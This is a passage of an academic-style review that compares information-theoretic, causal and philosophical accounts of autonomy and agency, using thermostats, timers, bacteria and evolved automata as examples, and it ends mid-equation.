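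- A timer alternates between on and off, and its starting state is random. Knowing the weather doesn't help to predict the next state, but knowing the present state settles it, so $A_0 = 1$ bit.
- A thermostat turns the heater on when it is cold, turns it off when it is hot and leaves it as it was when it is mild. The present state matters only in mild weather, which occurs a third of the time. When it is mild, the heater is equally likely to be on or off, so $A_0 = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ bit.

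If the observer also knows the weather one step earlier, the thermostat's score falls to $A_1 = 1/9$ bit, because the observer is now uncertain only if it was mild both times, which has probability 1/9. The timer still scores 1 bit. With $k$ readings of the weather, the thermostat scores $1/3^k$ bit, because its memory contains only a trace of earlier weather. Also including the heater's earlier state would make no difference. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that this holds generally for systems of this kind, because earlier states affect the next state only through the present ones.

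The measure therefore tracks independence from the environment, so systems that ignore their surroundings score higher. Replacing the thermostat's sensor with a clock would triple its score. Making the thermostat less responsive would also raise it. If its dead band were so wide that 80% of the weather counted as mild, $A_0$ would be 0.8 bits. A switch that has rusted in an unknown position scores a full bit, because its present state perfectly predicts its next state and the weather predicts neither.

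A thermostat without memory scores even lower than one with a narrow dead band. If it turns the heater on when it is cold and off otherwise, it scores 0, the same as a remote-controlled switch. The thermostat and the switch produce the same record of weather and heating, so no measure based on that record alone could distinguish them, even though only the thermostat is weakly autonomous.

The timer's score also depends on what the observer knows, because it comes from uncertainty about whether the timer is on or off at a given moment. If the environment includes the time of day and the observer knows the schedule, no uncertainty remains and the timer scores 0. Bertschinger's 2009 research report on the measure notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, which fits these results. The score depends on whether a system carries information that its recorded environment lacks.

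### Systems that change their environment

$A_m$ can be too low when a system affects its environment, as a real heater does by warming its room. Suppose the timer also controls a lamp, and the lamp counts as part of the environment. Anyone who can see the lamp can work out whether the timer is on. Knowing the timer's state then adds no information, so the timer's score drops from 1 bit to 0, even though it controls the lamp.

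Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend $A_m$ for systems that can't influence their environment. When a system has full control over its environment, they ignore the environment's history and use the mutual information between consecutive states instead:

$$
A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n).
$$

This gives the timer 1 bit with or without the lamp.

The two measures differ in how they assign credit. As Krakauer and colleagues show, one can divide the total information that the system and the environment provide about the next state in two ways:

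$$
\begin{aligned}
I(S_n, E_n; S_{n+1}) &= I(S_{n+1}; E_n) + \underbrace{I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n)}_{A_0} \\
&= \underbrace{I(S_{n+1}; S_n)}_{A^*} + I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n).
\end{aligned}
$$

For the thermostat with memory, the total is 1 bit. Crediting the weather first assigns 2/3 of a bit to the weather and 1/3 to the thermostat. Crediting the thermostat first assigns only about 0.08 bits to the thermostat and 0.92 to the weather. The thermostat's share is so small in the second case because its present state predicts its next one poorly unless the observer also knows that the weather is mild.

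Most closed-loop systems influence their environment without fully controlling it. A heater that is on now was probably on a minute ago, but this could be because the thermostat stored a bit or because the room is still cold, and observation can't always show which. For cases where researchers know how the parts interact, Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure. Causal measures use interventions, which set the system's state from outside to see what follows. For example, someone could flip the thermostat's stored bit while holding the temperature fixed. This would change what the heater does next if the temperature were inside the dead band, but not if it were well below it.

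Some ambiguity remains even with interventions. For example, a lamp has a button that toggles it between on and off, and at each step a person presses the button with probability 1/2. Neither the lamp's state nor the button press alone helps predict whether the lamp will be on next, but together they determine it. This is the logical function XOR, Krakauer and colleagues' standard example of synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that synergy remains a problem, since one can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. The lamp has $A^* = 0$ but $A_0 = 1$ bit, the same as the timer, even though a person causes every change.

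The table shows how poorly the scores match weak autonomy. All of them are in bits.

| System | $A_0$ | $A_1$ | $A^*$ | Weakly autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled heater | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Thermostat without memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Thermostat with memory | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Timer with a random start | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Push-button lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Switch rusted in an unknown position | 1 | 1 | 1 | No: it has only one possible action |

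A finer breakdown helps with the push-button lamp. Ingel and colleagues use a method that splits the information about the next state into a part that only the system provides (its unique part), a part that only the environment provides, a part that either provides (the shared part) and a part that requires both (the synergy). $A_0$ adds the system's unique part to the synergy, while $A^*$ adds it to the shared part. By this method, the timer's bit is all unique to the system and the lamp's is all synergy. Researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate these parts, so in less clear-cut cases the answer can depend on the method of calculation.

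Ingel and colleagues used this breakdown to track learning programs during training. One program had to collect food that appeared in the corners of a five-by-five grid, and another had to memorise and imitate a repeating sequence of actions. Some parts of the breakdown correlated strongly with how much reward the programs earned and with how they behaved when the researchers disturbed their observations. The measures are more useful for this kind of analysis than for deciding whether something is autonomous, because they show how much a program relies on its memory rather than on what it currently observes.

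The choice of boundary affects the scores too. Krakauer and colleagues prove that enlarging a system can never reduce $A_0$ or $A^*$. Two unconnected timers, for example, score 2 bits when treated as a single system. To find natural boundaries, Krakauer and colleagues therefore propose also measuring how much new information flows in from the environment, $I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$. Expanding the boundary is justified if autonomy goes up and this inflow goes down. The inflow to each timer is already 0, so combining them is not justified.

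### Prediction from a system's own past

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) offers a measure that is easier to apply to recorded data. Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one variable's past improves predictions of another. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, tests whether a variable's own past improves predictions of its future that are otherwise based only on the past of external variables.

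One fits two linear models to the data. The restricted model predicts the system from the environment's past, and the full model adds the system's own past. G-autonomy is the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances:

$$
\text{G-autonomy} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance of the restricted model}}{\text{error variance of the full model}}.
$$

G-autonomy is 0 if the system's own past doesn't help predict its next state. For the thermostat with memory, suppose cold, mild and hot are coded as 1, 0 and −1, and the heater as 1 when on and −1 when off. Predicting the heater's next state from the present weather alone leaves an error variance of 1/3. Adding the heater's present state reduces it to 2/9, so the G-autonomy is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. For the timer, the full model makes no errors, so the ratio of error variances has no upper limit. The remote-controlled heater scores 0.

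The push-button lamp also scores 0, unlike on $A_0$, but only because a linear model can't represent how the button and the lamp's state combine. The same limitation would hide real dependence on internal states in a more complicated system.

Seth tested the measure, G-autonomy, on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. This suggests that the measure doesn't only pick out systems that are oblivious to their surroundings, since an animal adapted to its surroundings can still depend heavily on its own past when it acts.

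### Comparing the measures on evolved automata

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many candidate measures on the same set of simple simulated agents. A small network of sensors, motors and up to four internal units controlled each agent. Simulated evolution shaped both the network's wiring and the logical function of each unit, so agents could be equally good at a task but have very different insides.

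The task was to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. There were three conditions:

- Two symbols had fixed meanings, so an agent didn't have to remember anything about them.
- Two symbols had meanings that changed at random between trials, so an agent had to find out which was which and remember it.
- Four symbols had meanings that changed at random.

Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions in each condition and took one agent from the last generation of each. She analysed the 97 agents that completed every training path, of which 50, 31 and 16 came from the three conditions respectively. (Some agents may have completed the paths without the memory that the task was meant to require, by using slower strategies.)

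The version of $A_m$ based on observed behaviour, calculated over four steps of sensor readings, was close to 0 bits when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit in the other two conditions. It hardly varied between agents in the same condition, so it seems to have measured what the task required rather than how any particular agent worked. The causal version, calculated by setting the networks to states that they might never enter while following a path, varied a lot between agents in the same condition. The correlation between the two versions was 0.70.

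Other measures differed more sharply. Albantakis included integrated information (Φ), which comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a single whole. Φ is 0 for any network without loops between its units, however well the agent performs, and it had no clear correlation with measures of how closed a system is to information from outside. She also calculated how much an agent's internal units contributed to the direct causes of its movements, which didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent's internal units contributed a lot although its Φ was 0 and its causal $A_m$ was low, while another's contributed little although its causal $A_m$ was intermediate.

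Contribution to movement is arguably the measure closest to weak autonomy, which is about what determines a system's interactions. But it measures only the role of internal units, not sensors. The memoryless thermostat has no internal units in this sense, so it would presumably score 0 again. None of these measures tests for goals either, which is a separate problem.

Albantakis argues that causal measures are preferable when researchers know a system's full workings, as she did. By these measures, two systems can behave identically and still differ in autonomy. The operator and the memoryless thermostat are an everyday example, although there the difference lies outside the heater. Causal measures are hard to apply to most real systems because they require knowing how the system would respond in every possible state.

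She also questions how the measures treat memory. The 1 bit that $A_m$ measured in the agents was probably their memory of what the symbols meant, and she expects that it might disappear if the measure included more past sensor readings, just as the thermostat's score shrinks with each extra reading of the weather. Discounting memory makes sense if the question is where a system's information ultimately came from. But Albantakis thinks it would be wrong to discount memory altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings. On that view, the thermostat's 1/3 of a bit is a small but real degree of autonomy, because past weather can determine what the heater does when the present weather doesn't.

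## Why does running without direction not make a system an agent?

Weak autonomy is about what determines a system's actions, while agency is usually about what the actions are for. An irrigation timer, for example, can score a full bit on an information-theoretic measure of autonomy without having any goals of its own. The four main arguments that a system can run without direction and still not be an agent vary in strength and don't all rule out the same systems.

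### Almost everything would qualify

One argument is simply that weak autonomy is too common:

1. Almost every unattended machine is weakly autonomous, and so is every organism.
2. Calling something an agent should help to explain what it does, and a word that applied to all of these would explain very little.
3. So weak autonomy is not enough for agency.

Froese and colleagues make a similar complaint about autonomy itself, arguing that behavioural accounts include so much that they threaten to make the concept meaningless. Stan Franklin, for example, wrote that the overriding concern of any autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, is what to do next. Froese and colleagues read this kind of language as loose metaphor. It is hard to read it any other way, since saying that a thermostat has a "concern" adds nothing to a description of what it does.

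We learn little about a watering timer from the fact that nobody directs it. We learn that nobody will correct it, so it will open the valve at six even if the hose has come off. If we know that a dog is trying to reach a bowl of food, we can predict much more, such as that it will go round a fence in its way.

The best reply is that a property can be both common and important, as mass is. Weak autonomy also excludes some things, such as rolling rocks and remote-controlled toy cars. Perhaps agents are more common than people think. This reply defeats the argument as it stands, because a word can still apply when it becomes less useful. Narrow definitions also have drawbacks. Froese and colleagues point out that the constitutive approach is more precise but applies mainly to actual organisms, which leaves out most research on artificial life. Still, if "agent" meant only "weakly autonomous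 system", we would need another word for whatever the dog has that the timer lacks.

### Somebody else chose the goals

Perhaps what the dog has is goals of its own. This suggests a second argument:

1. A full agent acts for goals of its own.
2. A machine's goals belong to the people who designed it.
3. So a machine is not a full agent, however long it runs without help.

Froese and colleagues quote an early version of this argument from the roboticists Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who object that a robot is hardly autonomous if "its behavior is largely dictated by the experimenter". Popa (2021) makes the argument about goals instead of behaviour in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

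The difference matters for machines that learn. Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. A simple chatbot with a limited set of lines can only do what its programmers arranged. A program that uses machine learning might come to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and might adopt sub-goals, such as getting the user to seek help. Nolfi and Floreano's objection has less force here because nobody dictated the program's behaviour in detail, but the designers still chose the overall goal of improving the user's mental health. Popa, who is mainly concerned with responsibility, is willing to call such a program an agent in a minimal sense. A machine that only runs through a predetermined sequence by itself isn't an agent even in this sense.

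Popa applies the same reasoning to artificial organisms that can reproduce. Reproduction counts as an ordinary animal's own goal. But researchers might give an artificial organism the ability to reproduce because this uses fewer resources than making each generation from scratch, and Popa thinks reproduction would then be the researchers' goal rather than the organism's.

One objection is that people don't choose most of their goals either. Evolution made us want food and company, and parents and teachers supplied much of the rest. If a goal has to originate inside a system to be its own, humans have hardly any goals of their own.

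Popa's account suggests a remaining difference between animals and machines. Natural selection has no purposes, so an animal's traits only look designed, whereas a machine's designers had a purpose in mind. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether a goal is the machine's own. If parents raise a daughter to take over the family farm and she grows up to love farming, running the farm is her goal as well as theirs. And if a thermostat came together by chance in a scrapyard, keeping the room at 20 °C would be no more its own goal than if someone had designed it.

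Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, also play down a system's origins. They don't think any artificial system so far is alive. But they think that if people made a truly autonomous system, its being autonomous or alive would matter more than its being artificial. If a laboratory built an exact copy of a natural bacterium, molecule by molecule, Popa's view seems to imply that the copy's goals would belong to the laboratory, while the original's goals would be survival and reproduction. That is hard to believe, because both bacteria would swim towards food by the same chemistry, and both would die if they didn't find any.

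Another possible difference is that people, unlike a watering timer, can question the goals they were given. The farmer's daughter can decide to become a violinist. But this is strong autonomy, and requiring it for agency would exclude bacteria and probably many animals too.

The argument from origins therefore doesn't work by itself. The scrapyard thermostat and the laboratory bacterium suggest that whether a system is an agent depends on its present relation to its goal, not on where the goal came from.

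### Nothing is at stake for the system

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to say what that relation is. They start from a description that they hope is uncontroversial, on which an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within a specific environment. They then turn this into three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the boundary.
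- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail.

They consider each condition necessary and all three together sufficient for minimal agency. The argument about weak autonomy is then short:

1. An agent has to meet all three conditions.
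2. A system can control its interactions without direct outside intervention and fail at least one of them.
3. So a weakly autonomous system need not be an agent.

The first four rows of this table give Barandiaran and colleagues' own verdicts. The last two apply their conditions to the timer and the thermostat.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norm | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
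| Kitten while its mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irrigation timer | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |

#### Individuality

Nothing about a timer determines whether the valve is part of it. Its parts also don't need one another to keep running, so if the valve jams, the clock still runs.

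The bacterium is different because its metabolism and membrane depend on each other. Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition requires this kind of network, in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. The boundary is where this mutual dependence ends. Food lies outside it because the bacterium depends on food but the food doesn't depend on the bacterium.

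They also give a regress argument for this condition. If an agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would be another agent that needed its own observer, and so on. This shows that some agents must define their own boundaries, but not that all of them must, since the people who draw a boundary around a thermostat could be agents that don't need anyone to draw theirs.

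#### Asymmetry

Barandiaran and colleagues considered two simpler ways to define the active source of an interaction, but both have problems. The first is to pick the side that supplies the energy, but the wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird, which still steers by small movements of its wings. The second is to measure statistically how much each side influences the other. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with the air and gravity in almost the same way, except for a split second at the top, so measures based on correlations would probably miss the difference without a large sample of nearly identical falls.

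They settled on modulation, which means changing the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Write $S$ for the state of the agent, $E$ for the state of the environment and $Q$ for all the conditions on how they interact. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dS}{dt} &= F_Q(S, E), \\
\frac{dE}{dt} &= G_Q(S, E), \\
\Delta p &= H_T(S), \qquad p \in Q.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, because each state can affect how the other changes. The asymmetry comes from the last line, in which the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, $p$, for some period $T$. The diver, for example, starts on solid ground. A few muscle movements change the conditions so much that the diver goes into free fall, though the same movements far from the edge would only produce a hop.

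A thermostat seems to modulate its interaction with the room too. The room cools according to one law while the heater is off and warms according to another while it is on, and the thermostat switches between them. If $p$ is the state of the heater, the thermostat changes $p$. But one could equally treat the heater's state as an ordinary variable inside $S$, and then the last line isn't needed. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller can often choose between these descriptions, and call it a potential problem for their formalization. The same choice arises for the timer and its valve, which is why both have "arguably" in the table. (Strictly, they regard individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions, so a system without it can't meet either.)

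#### A norm of the system's own

A tremor shows why activity isn't enough for agency. The person is a well-defined individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't respond to any norm that the person's body generates.

Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the laws of nature, a thermostat can fail. If its contact sticks, the room gets too hot, but this is a failure only by the householder's standard. An overheated room doesn't harm the thermostat unless the heat is extreme, and a dead lawn doesn't harm the timer. A bacterium that swims away from food, however, runs out of the energy and materials it needs to go on existing. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not model agency with systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside.

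Popa overlooks this restriction. She bases her case for minimal agency in AI on only the opening description in Barandiaran and colleagues' account, in which a system acts according to "a certain goal or norm". She then says that designers set the norms of AI systems. Under the restriction, these systems wouldn't be agents.

#### What self-maintenance adds to control

Moreno, Matteo Mossio and some other philosophers of biology think that an organism controls its interactions in order to maintain itself. Moreno and colleagues distinguish constitutive processes, which make the system what it is, from interactive processes, whose function is to control its exchanges with the environment. For example, a cell pumps ions out through its membrane, against their natural direction of flow, to prevent an osmotic crisis. The pumping needs a chain of reactions inside the cell, so it depends on the cell's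 organization, which in turn depends on the pumping.

Control and self-maintenance can exist separately. After a small puff of air, a candle flame heats up again and restores the upward flow of air that feeds it. It maintains itself to some extent, but Moreno and colleagues deny that it is autonomous, because it only reacts and can't select what to do. A thermostat can select, but its selections don't maintain it. A bacterium also selects what to do, and its selections help keep it alive.

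Self-maintenance helps explain why a system is still there, which control alone doesn't. A thermostat's rule explains why the room stays near 20 °C, but any explanation of why the thermostat is there has to mention people who wanted a warm room. A cell's ion pumps help explain why the cell and the pumps themselves are still there. Self-maintenance also gives a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer's wishes.

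#### Is self-maintenance the right norm?

The best reply is that agents do many things that don't help them survive. Pacific salmon die after they spawn. A person on a hunger strike is plainly acting, but against their own metabolism. If agency required every action to help the agent survive, these wouldn't count as actions.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer, because on their account norms could come from the need to maintain habits, psychological stability or a social identity, as well as from biological survival. The hunger striker may be maintaining a political commitment at the expense of their body. The salmon is harder to explain this way, unless spawning maintains something larger than the fish. This answer also explains why, on their account, being alive is enough for agency but isn't required. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions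 don't mention being alive. She argues that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can count groups and combinations of humans and machines as autonomous agents.

But once any self-sustaining process counts, quite simple software may qualify. Suppose that two programs restart each other after a crash and free up disk space when they are about to run out. Each depends on the other, either would eventually stop if it ran alone, and what they do to the disk helps to keep them running, so they seem to meet the definition as worded. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a central controller, but they admit that this is difficult to spell out. It is therefore clear how their definition applies to the timer, the thermostat and the bacterium, but much less clear how it applies to artificial systems that maintain their own operation.

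### No beliefs or desires

Many philosophers would exclude the bacterium too. On what Popa calls the standard theory of action, which goes back largely to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, to act is basically to act intentionally, and this is closely connected with acting for a reason. If someone takes coffee from the cupboard, the cause is a desire for coffee together with a belief that there is some in the cupboard. The argument is:

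1. A system acts only if internal states such as beliefs and desires cause what it does in the right way.
2. A system can control its interactions without having any such states.
3. So a weakly autonomous system need not be able to act, and something that can't act isn't an agent.

The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases where a desire causes a movement that isn't an action. For example, someone might want coffee so badly that their hand shakes and knocks the tin out of the cupboard, which isn't the same as taking it out.

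The thermostat has an internal state that resembles a belief, in that it normally matches the temperature and causes the thermostat to turn on the heater. But beliefs usually combine with different desires to produce different actions. Someone who believes that it is cold may light a fire, put on a coat or go skating. The thermostat's reading of 18.8 °C can only turn on the heater. The timer doesn't even have a state that matches anything in the garden.

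Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, uses "reason" much more broadly, to include information, purposes, goals and norms. He points out that a whisper carrying about $10^{-9}$ joules could set millions of people moving to another country, while pushing them there would take roughly $10^9$ to $10^{15}$ joules. Slightly longer days in spring can likewise start the migration of billions of birds. He thinks such a large difference in energy needs an explanation, and that the explanation involves reasons. But a large difference in energy can't be what distinguishes agents, because a tiny movement of a thermostat's contact can switch on a heater of several kilowatts.

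The usual objection to the standard theory is that if acting requires mental representations, then animals that lack them never act. Popa mentions that some skilled human actions may also be a problem. A pianist playing a fast passage probably doesn't have a separate desire and belief for each note. A defender can say that an intention to play the whole piece causes all the notes, which seems reasonable for the pianist but doesn't help with a spider building its web. Another reply is to deny that having beliefs requires the right kind of internal state.

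### The intentional stance

In Philosophy Now, Dennett describes the intentional stance as the strategy of interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs, desires and rationality. We can take this stance towards a person, an animal or a chess computer. We can even take it towards a thermostat, by saying that it "wants" to keep the room at the set-point and forms a new "belief" whenever its sensor's reading changes. Popa quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as any system we can predict and explain this way, "whatever its innards".

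Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. On the first, whether someone has a belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the second, it depends at least partly on interpretation, like whether they have style or talent. The standard theory fits the first view better because it requires beliefs to be internal causes.

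The stance is more than a manner of speaking, because it lets people make predictions that would otherwise be very difficult. In an example from *The intentional stance*, a Martian predicts a human's car journey by laboriously calculating physical movements, while someone from Earth predicts it by considering what the driver wants. The second method would look like magic to the Martian, because the person from Earth knows that the driver will get back into the car after buying a bottle at a shop, and that the car will arrive even though it has to slow down at an intersection to avoid a collision.

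But the intentional stance requires more than weak autonomy. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that we take the stance because it gives the right predictions and no other stance would work as well. For a computer, an alternative is the design stance, which predicts what an object will do from what its makers designed it to do. The design stance is all we need for the timer. We could say that the timer wants the valve open at six and believes that it is now six, but we would learn nothing that isn't on the dial. So although the timer runs unattended all summer, we have no reason to treat it as having beliefs.

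The thermostat is a borderline case. Someone who has never seen inside it can predict that it will respond to an open window by attributing to it a "desire" for 20 °C. But the designer's rule gives the same prediction and also covers what happens inside the dead band. So the thermostat is an intentional system if the intentional stance only has to predict its behaviour, and probably isn't if the stance has to work better than the alternatives. The looser criterion brings back the triviality problem, because with enough ingenuity one can find a belief and a desire to fit almost any regular behaviour.

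### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offered another notion of agency that doesn't require mental states. As Popa explains, their notion depends on choosing a level of abstraction, which is a collection of observable features, each with a defined set of possible values. At the level they choose, an agent must be interactive, which means that it and its environment can affect each other. It must also be autonomous, which means that it can change its state without an outside stimulus. Finally, it must be adaptable, which means that its interactions can teach it new rules for changing state.

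"Autonomy" here is one of three requirements for being an agent, and it isn't quite the same as weak autonomy. The timer meets this requirement, because its clock opens the valve without any stimulus. The thermostat arguably doesn't, because it switches only when the temperature changes. The thermostat is interactive, though, and the timer barely is, since nothing in the garden affects it. Neither is adaptable, because both follow the same rule for years, so neither is an agent.

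A thermostat that learns could meet all three requirements. Suppose it records when the residents turn up the dial and, after a few weeks, begins to heat the house at half past five without waiting for them. At the level of abstraction of someone who lives in the house, it responds, acts unprompted and changes its rules.

Whether a learning thermostat is adaptable depends on how much of it one looks at. It may seem adaptable to its user but not to its designer, because the procedure by which it learns could itself be a fixed rule. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), develops this criticism. It separates the user's level of abstraction from the designer's, and considers programs that run from tables they can't modify, can modify, or can fully modify. At the designer's level, an unmodifiable table distinguishes an artificial agent from a human. The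 paper is mainly about moral agency, but the point applies to adaptability in general.

Popa objects instead that the three criteria don't mention goals. A system could respond, act unprompted and change its rules without having a goal. This is a good objection if agency means acting for a goal, but Floridi and Sanders deliberately chose a level of abstraction that leaves out such features so that they could describe humans and machines in the same way.

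### Agents that aren't autonomous

All the accounts so far treat agency as something more demanding than running without direction. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, put the two the other way round. They wanted precise definitions that programmers could build on, so they wrote their framework in Z, a formal language for specifying software. It has three nested categories:

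- An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions that it is capable of.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to achieve in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can generate goals.

An agent's goal can belong to someone else and need not exist inside the agent. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds coffee for someone, because it serves that person's goal. It would also be an agent if someone used it upside down as a paperweight. If it serves no purpose, it is only an object. Luck and d'Inverno describe a half-full cup of lemon tea in a café. The customer regards the cup as an agent storing tea, but a waiter who thinks nobody is using it sees an object to clear away.

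This makes agency easier to acquire than weak autonomy. The cup doesn't select between actions, so it isn't weakly autonomous, but it can still be an agent. A rock is an agent while someone uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Programs are agents too, because they serve their programmers' goals, but they have no motivations.

Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to avoid an infinite regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own goals. Their example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals to do with tyres, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power is low and of pausing when it might overheat. They call it autonomous because nobody imposes these particular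 goals on it.

Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably be less willing to call the robot an agent. Recharging helps keep the robot running, unlike anything a thermostat does. But the robot doesn't produce or repair its own parts, and "hunger" is a norm that somebody gave it. Both accounts require an internal source of goals, but Luck and d'Inverno allow a designer to install it.

Luck and d'Inverno's framework also shows that a system can be weakly autonomous without being an agent, even when the standard for agency is very low. Suppose a thermostat keeps heating a house after the owner has died and nobody wants the house warm. It switches on and off as it did before, so its weak autonomy hasn't changed. But on their account it has stopped being an agent, because it no longer serves anyone's goal.

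### What depends on the account

Luck and d'Inverno mention a robot that has power but no goal, which could at best move its actuators at random. If a random-number generator inside it determines each movement, nobody directs the robot and one of its own internal states selects what it does, so it is weakly autonomous. But it doesn't serve a goal, and treating it as rational doesn't help to predict it. It doesn't respond to its surroundings or learn from them, and no beliefs or desires cause its movements. Like the tremor, its movements also can't succeed or fail by any norm of its own. So the robot isn't an agent on any of these accounts, and all of them imply that running without direction isn't sufficient for agency.

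Whether a particular weakly autonomous system is an agent depends on the account of agency. Luck and d'Inverno count a thermostat as an agent if it is in a house where people want to be warm, and Dennett allows us to treat it as one. By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, it is an agent only if it learns, and it isn't one according to Barandiaran and colleagues or the standard theory. A bacterium is an agent according to Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent to have something at stake, but not according to the standard theory, which requires an agent to have reasons. People who disagree about these cases therefore mostly disagree about what agency is, and learning more about how thermostats or bacteria work is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

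## What test separates an agent from a device running a fixed routine?

A device here is a system best described by a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, without reference to goals. Researchers have proposed two formal tests for telling devices from agents. Both build on Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if its goals usefully explain its behaviour. One test changes what the system's actions do and checks whether its rule changes too. The other compares how well goals and fixed rules predict what the system does.

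### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this test, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

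They make this precise with causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The graph is $D \to X \to U$, where $D$ is the mouse's choice, $X$ is its position and $U$ is whether it gets the cheese.

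This graph shows what the choice affects, but not whether the mouse chose it for that reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which describes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is $p$, the mechanism of $U$ is $q$, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can then change $p$ or $q$ and see whether the decision rule changes. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, so the best choice varies as follows:

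| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch sides when the experimenter changes either number, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right won't.

A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. If its position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure finds the right agents and goals. Some are demanding, such as the assumptions that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change each mechanism however they like.

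The agent also has to be able to find out about the change. A mouse that doesn't know the ice is different will go right as before, however much it wants the cheese. Failing to adapt on the first trial might only show ignorance, so one solution is to run many trials with the same change and record what the mouse does once it has finished learning.

### The rewired thermostat

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder, so the unit stays on. More trials don't help, because the thermostat doesn't keep track of what happened the last time it switched the unit on. It still responds to the temperature, but its rule for responding stays the same, so it isn't an agent.

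Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion if the system includes the process that created the thermostat. If the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have made the thermostat switch on when the room was too hot. This larger system therefore adapts, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think it is often the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

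The two verdicts are useful for different purposes. The larger system matters for predicting what the manufacturer's next thermostat will do. But if someone rewires the heater while the owner is on holiday, the designers' ability to adapt won't keep the house warm.

A system's origins can also matter when nobody rewires anything. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content-recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If engineers built the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change its predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. By their test, the system may be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed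 way.

### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that needs only a record of what a system observed and did. They consider two families of hypotheses. Device hypotheses are rules that give the probability of each action after each history. Agent hypotheses say that the system has a certain goal and usually takes the best available action for achieving it. If the two families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

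$$
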